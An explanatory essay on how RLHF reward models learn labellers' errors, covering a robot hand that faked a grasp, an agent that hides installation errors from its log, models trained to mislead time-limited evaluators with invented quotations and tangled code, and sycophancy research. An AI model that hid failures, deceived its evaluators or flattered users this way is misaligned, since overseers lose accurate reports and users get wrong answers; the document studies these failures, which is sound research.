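### Why a real reward model might not get there

**Errors may be harder to learn than the truth.** The human simulator has to model how a person reasons, while the direct translator only has to model how the predictor represents each human concept. A training method that penalised complexity might therefore favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues reply that the complexity of simulating a person is fixed, whereas translation gets more complex as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, even counting the people in a room could require a very complicated translation.

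They are more hopeful about penalising computing time, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for other ways to favour the translator and received 197 proposals. Its summary of them describes a possible failure for each main type.

One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the situation barely changes. For example, a thief might put up a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, and the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's answer stays "stolen". But if the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would be a tiny change with a large effect on the meaning, and the translator's answers would jump too.

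How easily an ordinary reward model learns a labeller's error probably depends on the error. A preference for long answers is much easier to learn than correctness, but a subtle misunderstanding of statistics may be harder.

**Pretraining may make the true concept easier to learn.** A language model reads a vast amount of text before it sees any labels, so it may already have a usable concept of a correct answer or a happy person. Tyre suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy situations might specify the concept well enough, even if nobody can define it. Wentworth agrees that an AI system would form such a concept, and thinks it wouldn't need labels to do so. But he expects it to also form a concept of the rating process. Whenever the two concepts conflict during training, following the ratings earns more reward.

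Tyre replies that the order of learning may matter. A system might learn simple rules, such as not harming people, long before it understands how raters work, and some of those rules might survive. Wentworth thinks this depends on how AI develops. They are mostly discussing what a policy ends up pursuing, and Wentworth notes that Yudkowsky's point 20 assumes the system optimises for ratings. A reward model is a simpler case because its only task is to predict ratings. Pretraining may give it a good starting point, but every labelling error in the data still pushes it towards modelling the raters.

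**Training stops before a perfect fit.** That pull is stronger when errors are more common. Suppose labellers split 73–27 on every pair, and the majority favours the worse answer in one pair out of 1,000. A reward model that always favours the better answer then has an average penalty only 0.0005 above the minimum of 0.58, a difference of less than 0.1%. Training could easily stop before removing that difference. If the majority is wrong in one pair out of ten, the difference is about 8%, and ordinary training would probably learn the pattern of errors.

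Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if a reporter's training would favour the translator when the labels are perfect, it will also tolerate a small number of errors. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and using a second AI system to point out how that person might be mistaken. Preference labels probably contain far more shared error than such a reporter could tolerate.

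**Moderate optimisation may never reach the answers that labellers badly misjudge.** Tyre asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model should be disastrous. Wentworth answers that small inaccuracies are harmless if the model is approximately right everywhere, but that human ratings are very wrong in some situations. The disagreement is then about whether a policy reaches those situations. One commenter on the dialogue suspects that the optimists are imagining much weaker optimisation than the pessimists.

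Another commenter reports a theorem about a score that is the sum of true value and error. If the two are independent and extreme values of both are sufficiently rare, selecting ever harder on the score raises true value without limit. A third commenter objects to the independence assumption. The vault example supports this objection, because a plan that hacks the camera gets a high score by fooling people.

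A KL penalty can keep a policy away from such answers, but the protection can fail abruptly as β falls. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, and labellers would score it three points above everything else. Under the objective described earlier, a policy trained on a perfect model of the labellers gives this answer about once in 2,500 attempts at β = 0.5, and 77% of the time at β = 0.2.

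The accuracy of the reward model can make the same difference. If a weaker reward model learned only half of the labellers' error and scored the bad answer 1.5 points above the rest, the policy would give that answer 0.2% of the time at β = 0.2. If developers then replaced this reward model with the perfect one and kept β the same, the policy would usually give the bad answer.

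## Evaluators who cannot see or check everything

In 2017, a simulated robot hand misled its evaluators much as the hacked camera does in the imaginary vault, though on a much smaller scale. People judged the hand from a flat video, and it learned to look as if it was holding an object. Evaluators may also see a log file but not the computer that produced it, or have three minutes to check an answer about a passage of several thousand words. Missing information like this can lead many people to err in the same direction, and a reward model can learn their error.

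### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

The hand appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing a training method the company developed with DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, an early form of RLHF. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot. A small neural network learned a reward from their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, where a clip's score is the sum of its rewards from moment to moment. People kept judging clips of the robot's latest behaviour throughout training.

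One robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so evaluators saw what looked like a grasp.

If evaluators can't tell this trick from a real grasp, a reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly gives both the same score, as in the vault example. The trick is presumably easier to learn, because the robot only has to move its hand to the right spot without grasping anything. Reinforcement learning would therefore tend to find the trick first.

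The reward model may even have had the information that the evaluators lacked. In the robotics tasks that Christiano, Leike and colleagues describe, people watched video, but the reward model received the robot's observations and actions, which include measurements such as positions and velocities. If the grasping task worked the same way, the reward model could in principle have detected the gap between hand and object, but it would not have learned from the labels that the gap mattered.

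The method allowed only for random human mistakes, by assuming that evaluators answered at random 10% of the time. This covers slips of attention, but not an illusion that fools people the same way every time. The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques (turning forces) that is in the standard versions of their robotics tasks, because evaluators can't see torques in a video.

Another failure in the same paper came from estimation error. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, one Pong policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The labels came from the game's true score, so they contained no mistakes. But the reward model had learned too little about the situations the policy later reached, and collecting labels throughout training largely solved the problem. That would not fix the robot hand,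 because new clips of the trick would fool evaluators again.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to judge depth. The fix worked without any change to the learning method. This is good evidence that the policy was exploiting a labelling error, although the new labels could also have corrected some estimation error. DeepMind (2020) later used the case to illustrate how human feedback can make a reward model inaccurate.

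So the robot probably used the trick because the reward model faithfully reproduced the evaluators' mistake. The robot clearly failed at the intended task, but nobody knows whether a less accurate reward model would have produced a better grasp. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the robot used the trick or how well the reward model predicted evaluators. The technical paper doesn't mention grasping, and it describes only one size of reward model for its robotics tasks, with two layers of 64 units each.

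A cruder reward model might have learned only that the hand should be close to the object, which would have discouraged hovering in front of the camera, or only that the hand should overlap the object on the screen, which would have encouraged the trick even more.

### A perfect model of a partly informed evaluator

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that the reward model makes no errors of its own and examine what can still go wrong under partial observability, when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Many chatbot users are already in this position. For example, a chatbot may read web pages that the user never opens before the user rates its answer.

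Let s be the full history of a task and G(s) its true value. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about how likely each possible history s′ is. The evaluator then values the observation at its average under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′), summed over every history s′ that the evaluator considers possible

Evaluators choose between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these apparent values in place of the true ones. If a given history always produces the same observation, an ordinary reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns G_obs exactly, apart from a constant added to every score. In the Gaussian model's terms, estimation error is zero, the reward model has learned all of the labelling error (c = 1), and that error is b = G_obs − G.

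A policy trained on this reward maximises its apparent value. The researchers define two ways in which it can go wrong compared with the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** on average, the policy looks better than the best policy, and evaluators overestimate it by more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy is truly worse than the best policy, and evaluators underestimate it by less.

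"Deceptive" here refers to the false beliefs that the policy produces and doesn't imply intention. Overjustification can be harmful even though it makes evaluators' beliefs more accurate. For example, a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser might spend all of it proving how much work got done. The adviser would be better informed, but they would have no time left to discuss what to do next.

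The main theorem concerns cases where the truly best policy doesn't look best and the best-looking policy isn't truly best. If observations are deterministic, the best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning is short, because for every policy, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If we replace the truly best policy with the one that looks best, the apparent value rises and the true value falls. This requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. It is called deceptive inflation when overestimation rises along with apparent value, and overjustification when underestimation falls along with true value.

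#### An agent that hides its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent sets up software on a user's computer. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers, with a 50% chance of success. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points.

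The evaluator sees only the log. If the log contains an error message, the evaluator knows that the installation failed and values the outcome at 1 − 5 = −4. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it, which is worth 1, or the installation failed and the agent hid the error, which is worth −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely values this log at −2, and therefore prefers it to a log that shows the error.

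| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and report any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A successful installation is worth 11 whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The honest attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. Hiding errors lowers the true value to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but raises the apparent value to 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. A policy trained on a perfect model of this evaluator hides its errors, which is deceptive inflation.

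The agent loses only half a point here, but the loss can be much larger. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 15 points instead of 6, and the evaluator suspects that a quarter of silent logs conceal one. Hiding errors still looks best to the evaluator, at 4.1 against 3.5 for honesty, but its true value is now −1.5, so the user would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

Greater suspicion can help. With the original costs, honesty looks best once the evaluator attributes more than five sixths of silent logs to hidden failures. But suspicion can also do harm when CUDA isn't worth attempting. Suppose that the installation has only a 10% chance of success and the evaluator attributes 90% of silent logs to hidden failures:

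| Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and report any error | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Stopping is now the right choice, but it produces a silent log that the evaluator distrusts. The trained policy overjustifies by attempting an installation that will almost certainly fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because stopping always looks worse than trying and hiding errors.

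The researchers also trained reward models on simulated evaluators in this example. Each reward model learned from the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of the eight possible histories, so there was no sampling error. In all ten runs with the values in the first table, the best policy for the learned reward hid its errors. When they varied the evaluator's suspicion and the penalty for hiding, the policy switched to honesty exactly where the theory predicted.

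#### What a perfect fit leaves open

By construction, the labelling error causes the whole failure. The example doesn't compare the perfect reward model with a weaker one, but the numbers in the first table allow a rough comparison. A weaker reward model would help only if its own error lowered the silent log's score below −4, because the honest policy would then win. At a score of −3, the agent would still hide its errors, and at 0 the incentive to hide them would be even stronger.

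The theory also assumes that evaluators weigh every possible history consistently. Real people don't, and the researchers regard this assumption as optimistic. But the theory also assumes that evaluators don't know which policy they are judging. If they reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved, its average apparent value would equal its average true value. Evaluators who discover a trick may therefore correct some of their errors, so fresh labels could help more than they do in a model where evaluators' beliefs are fixed.

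A reward model might be able to correct for what evaluators can't see if its designers knew the evaluators' beliefs. The designers could then look for true values that would explain the observed choices, given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small settings where ordinary training failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

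It failed in the first CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so designers can't tell from the evaluator's choices whether the evaluator especially values successes achieved with error messages switched off. This is a limited version of the ambiguity in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it remains even when the designers know exactly what evaluators believe. In practice they would also have to find out those beliefs, which differ from person to person.

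### A disputed experiment with evaluators short of time

Evaluators can also have all the relevant material but too little time to check it. Wen and colleagues studied this with human evaluators in two tasks. The first, the question-answering task described earlier, used passages of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to evaluate each answer and could consult the passage.

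In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve competition problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's automatic tests, which averaged 34 per problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

The researchers used three sources of reward. For question answering, one reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and another from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study, which set no time limit. The programming task had no reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests.

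Evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, earlier judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
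| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. Evaluators didn't try less hard either. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the model's work after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

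The trained models had become more convincing. The question-answering model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found persuasive, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

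As a check, the researchers trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests the flawed rewards caused most of the damage, but it doesn't show how much came from labelling error and how much from estimation error.

#### What the models could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found problems in this experiment's code while trying to build on it. During training, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86% to 88% as insufficient. The reward models received only the question, the possible answers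 and the policy's argument, without any of the passage.

A policy in this position can rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model can't identify it either. After Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model the original researchers released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

The critics then re-ran the Chatbot Arena version with three changes. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

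They conclude that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking they had reproduced, but another of their runs doesn't fit this explanation. When they withheld the information again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. They don't count this as reward hacking, because their definition requires the true reward to fall. But the reward model's score still rose without the policy becoming more correct, which is reward exploitation in the broader sense. The full passage clearly made a large difference to accuracy, but it's uncertain how much the other changes mattered.

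The re-run covered only one of the three versions and included no human evaluators, so nobody has measured whether people would still accept more wrong answers from a policy trained on full passages.

It is unclear whether the set-up was a mistake or a choice. Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions these restrictions, which is fair for the shortened passages. But an appendix table in the original paper does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. The table also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take this for shorthand.

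The original team replied that the restrictions were deliberate. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real evaluators, who have limited time and can't check every claim against a long article. They added that popular training software routinely shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. The argument about limited time is reasonable, but the evaluators in their own study had the passage and could look things up in it. The argument also doesn't justify shortening the policy's input, because a policy that can't read the evidence can't learn to answer correctly even from a perfect reward.

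#### Which kind of error the policies exploited

The missing passages also affect how far this case supports the concern about better reward models. In the earlier study that supplied one set of labels, judges had aids such as a tool that checked whether a quotation came from the passage. Some of their judgements therefore rested on facts that the reward model couldn't see. When a policy earned a high score with an invented quotation, the reward model probably failed to predict how such a judge would react, which is estimation error. With the passage, it could have predicted the judges better and recognised more of the correct answers.

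The re-run is consistent with this, since the policy was much better when the reward model was better informed. But the policy also received the passage, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the reward model.

The human results still matter because the policies also became better at persuading people who had the passage in front of them. But estimation error probably explains much of the exploitation in the question-answering task. That task also included no comparison of more and less accurate reward models, and correctness did not clearly fall.

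The programming task comes closer to showing the effect. The reward based on only the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The full set of tests, which defines correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49. Training on the full set made the model's programs more accurate, while training on the two easiest tests mostly made them more convincing. A developer who chose the reward that better predicted evaluators' judgements would have picked the two-test reward, the worse of the two.

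Chandna and colleagues found that in this task the software cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that evaluators struggled to read. They didn't repeat the training. The comparison also involves no learned reward model, and one of its two rewards is the intended target. It shows that a reward can agree with evaluators more closely and still train a worse policy, but not that this happens when developers improve a reward model trained on evaluators' labels.

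## Agreement with the user: preference models and the GPT-4o update

Labellers can err even with all the evidence and plenty of time, because people like to be agreed with. If a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that they think it can, an answer that agrees may please them more than one that explains why it can't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to seek human approval in unwanted ways, including flattery and backing down from a correct answer.

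Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. If labellers regularly reward that kind of agreement, a reward model can learn to reward it too, because the user's belief and the answer both appear in the text it scores.

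### What people and a preference model chose

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, first tested five assistants of the time and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To investigate why models agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from these features. With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though assertiveness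 was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

Optimisation can amplify even a preference this weak. At β = 0.1, a 56–44 split among labellers would raise the preferred answer's probability from 50% to 92% if nothing else in the reward offset it.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it was not trained on. A 52-billion-parameter preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained on the same data predicted about 72%. So the preference for agreement is probably not a subtle pattern that only the most accurate reward models can detect, although the regression relied on GPT-4 for the harder step of reading the answers.

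The researchers then tested whether the preference model used to train Claude 2 would score agreement above truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another preference model. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

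Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the full corrections to the sycophantic answers, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so some of their errors may have come from ignorance rather than a wish to be agreed with.

#### What selection did

Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3, used the preference model to select the best one (best-of-N sampling), and measured three kinds of sycophancy: giving a wrong answer that the user had suggested, repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, and praising work that the user liked. Selecting from more answers reduced the first two, whereas it should have increased sycophancy if the preference model favoured agreement in general. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became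 more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem and to praise work that the user liked.

The preference model's choices became less sycophantic when the researchers put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The exchange contained no facts about the questions, so the preference model must already have been able to recognise many of the truthful answers. Without the exchange, it still ranked some of them too low, and the labellers' preferences are a likely reason.

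In a harsher test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer the preference model rated highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one would have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. So on roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model rated a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

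This is good evidence that a reward model can favour sycophancy and that selection can exploit this. But the experiment used one preference model with two different inputs, so it doesn't show what a more accurate model of the same labellers would have done.

#### Agreement that was appropriate

Sharma and colleagues' regression did not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded 41,783 examples from three preference datasets with that distinction in mind. Most pairs in two of the datasets, and the largest group in the third, were ties:

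| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. On valid factual claims, for example, they were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's labellers, who came from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

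A reward model that fitted Community Alignment better should therefore become slightly less sycophantic on such claims, while one that fitted Chatbot Arena better should become more sycophantic. This is a prediction, because the study did not train any models on these datasets. Appropriate labels could also do harm if a crude reward model learned from them that agreement is good in general, which would be estimation error.

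### Model size and the stages of training

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported that sycophancy in language models rose steeply with model size. In its test, a user introduces themselves, states a view and asks a question with two possible answers, one of which fits that view. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the increase with size appeared even in models that had received none. Optimisation against a reward model therefore did not cause it, and the result is not evidence that larger reward models learn more of the labellers' bias.

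In a later run of the test on OpenAI's base models, which have learned only to continue text, larger models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. Their agreement with the user stayed between about 53% and 57%, where 50% is neutral. Two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did take the user's side.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The base models agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time on the questions from Perez and colleagues, so OpenAI's result doesn't hold for base models in general. Across three benchmarks and three models, training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models' sycophancy scores before that stage were at least 92% of their scores after it.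 Most of the sycophancy came from pretraining and from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

These results don't entirely rule out labellers' preferences as a cause of the sycophancy. Larger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote much of the material for the supervised stage. In all three preference datasets, the chosen answers also activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. The developers used methods that fit the policy directly to the chosen and rejected answers, with no separate reward model, so the study can't test whether a better one would help. It does show that sycophancy in a policy is weak evidence that the reward favours sycophancy.

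### When optimisation increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Since the best policy under a KL penalty reweights the starting policy's answers by e^(r/β),

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

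where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting policy's answers. Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average e^(r/β) than correcting ones.

If the starting policy agrees 40% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point above every correction, the agreement rate rises to 83% at β = 0.5. If the policy starts at 1%, the same reward raises the rate only to 7%. A policy that almost never endorses false beliefs is therefore fairly safe from a modest bias in the reward, though a large enough score gap would still make it agree most of the time.

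Under weak optimisation, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter more. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually good, scores 3. Agreement then has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3. If half the policy's answers agree at the start, the share rises to 55% at β = 2 but falls to 15% at β = 0.5, because stronger optimisation favours the unusually good corrections. Strong optimisation can also favour agreement when corrections score higher on average, if a few false answers are persuasive enough to score very highly.

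Best-of-N sampling works similarly. The change in agreement is N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. As N grows, the change depends increasingly on the highest-scoring answers.

### From labellers' bias to the reward

These results take the reward as given. To trace it back to labellers, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correction. If P is the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing answer, their bias statistic is

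B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the labellers' choices exactly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals B. For example, if labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on every mixed pair, B is 0.41, and a reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores agreeing answers 0.41 higher on average.

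B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine of every ten mixed pairs, but the agreeing answer in the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is −0.09 because the very lopsided loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

A real reward model doesn't fit perfectly. Let ε be the average absolute difference between its predicted probabilities and the labellers' actual ones on mixed pairs, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Theorem 5 of the paper then says

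reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

The proof uses the fact that the reward gap is the average log-odds that the reward model predicts, while B is the average log-odds in the labellers' choices. Log-odds change with the probability p at a rate of 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is at most 1 / (δ(1 − δ)) in the permitted range. An average error of ε in the probabilities can therefore make the reward gap differ from B by at most ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

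The paper states the theorem for a reward model fitted with unlimited data, where errors remain only because no set of scores can reproduce the labellers' choices. It gives an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward puts agreeing answers 0.07 behind. But the proof doesn't use the unlimited data, so the inequality also covers a reward model that makes errors because it is small or was trained on few labels. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of B + ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

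With B = 0.41 and δ = 0.2, the bounds are:

| Average error ε | Lower bound on agreement's lead | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.22 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Once ε falls below about 0.065, the reward is certain to reflect the labellers' bias. This is the clearest mathematical support for the second and third premises of the argument about stronger learners, because a reward model that fits closely enough cannot avoid the bias.

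But the bounds close in from both sides, so a worse fit doesn't necessarily carry less bias. Take two reward models that both have ε = 0.10. One predicts that agreement wins half of all mixed pairs, and the other predicts that it wins 70%. If the policy starts at 50% agreement and β is 0.2, optimisation has these effects:

| Reward model's prediction on mixed pairs | Agreement's lead | Agreement rate after training |
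|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% (perfect fit) | 0.41 | 88% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 99% |

Improving the first reward model until it fits perfectly makes the policy much more sycophantic, while improving the other makes the policy less sycophantic. As in the example of three answers, the effect depends on the direction in which the weaker reward model errs.

B is a net figure, so it can be negative if labellers' liking for truth outweighs their liking for agreement. If they choose the correction 60% of the time, B is −0.41, and a perfect reward model reduces the policy's agreement rate from 50% to 12%. A worse reward model that predicted a 55% win rate for agreement would raise the policy's agreement rate to 73%. On prompts like these, better label accuracy protects users.

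Developers also normally measure label accuracy over all pairs, and mixed pairs with a false belief may be a small share of them. Overall accuracy can therefore improve while ε on these pairs stays the same or grows.

### Tests of the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or an unjustified "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct them, and the reward models scored all 128. On about 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

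They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on prompts where it scored correction higher. The result is reassuring but not very surprising, since the same reward model was used to measure the gap and select the answers.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth. Reward models often score answers partly on length and format, regardless of agreement. In at least one prompt, the user asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue, so there was no false belief to correct.

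The reward models had roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the share of prompts favouring agreement was similar for all three. But the models also differed in architecture and training data, and the paper doesn't compare how well they predicted a common set of labels. It also doesn't measure B for the people who labelled their training data, so the link from labellers to reward remains a theoretical result.

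Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a judge affects a policy without a reward model in between. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. For each value, a language model wrote one scoring guide that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The guide that emphasised supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". A judge used one of these guides to score the answers of a 3-billion-parameter policy, and the researchers trained the policy on those scores with reinforcement learning.

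After 1,000 training steps, policies trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for the opposite values. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. The same judge supplied both the labels and the reward, so estimation error can't explain the difference. The difference is small, though, even with values selected to produce it, and for 20 values chosen at random it went in both directions.

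### A penalty for agreement, and who should label

If a bias in the reward makes a policy more sycophantic, one remedy is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest change that stops optimisation from raising the agreement rate above its starting level. The corrected reward is r − λA on prompts with a false belief, with

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If every agreeing answer leads by one point, λ is 1 and exactly cancels the lead. In the example with the unusually good corrections, λ is only 0.40 at β = 2, although agreement's average lead is 0.7. At β = 0.5 it is zero, because optimisation already favours correction.

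They prove that the policy trained with the penalty has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one. In this sense, it keeps as much as possible of whatever else the reward taught. The penalty doesn't remove the starting policy's sycophancy, which is a serious limit if Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy comes from earlier stages.

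The penalty also needs a detector for agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. The paper didn't train a policy with it, but cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. A policy trained with the penalty might learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, for example by framing the question selectively. And if developers can't tell true beliefs from false ones, they will also penalise appropriate agreement, which accounts for much of the preference for agreement in human data.

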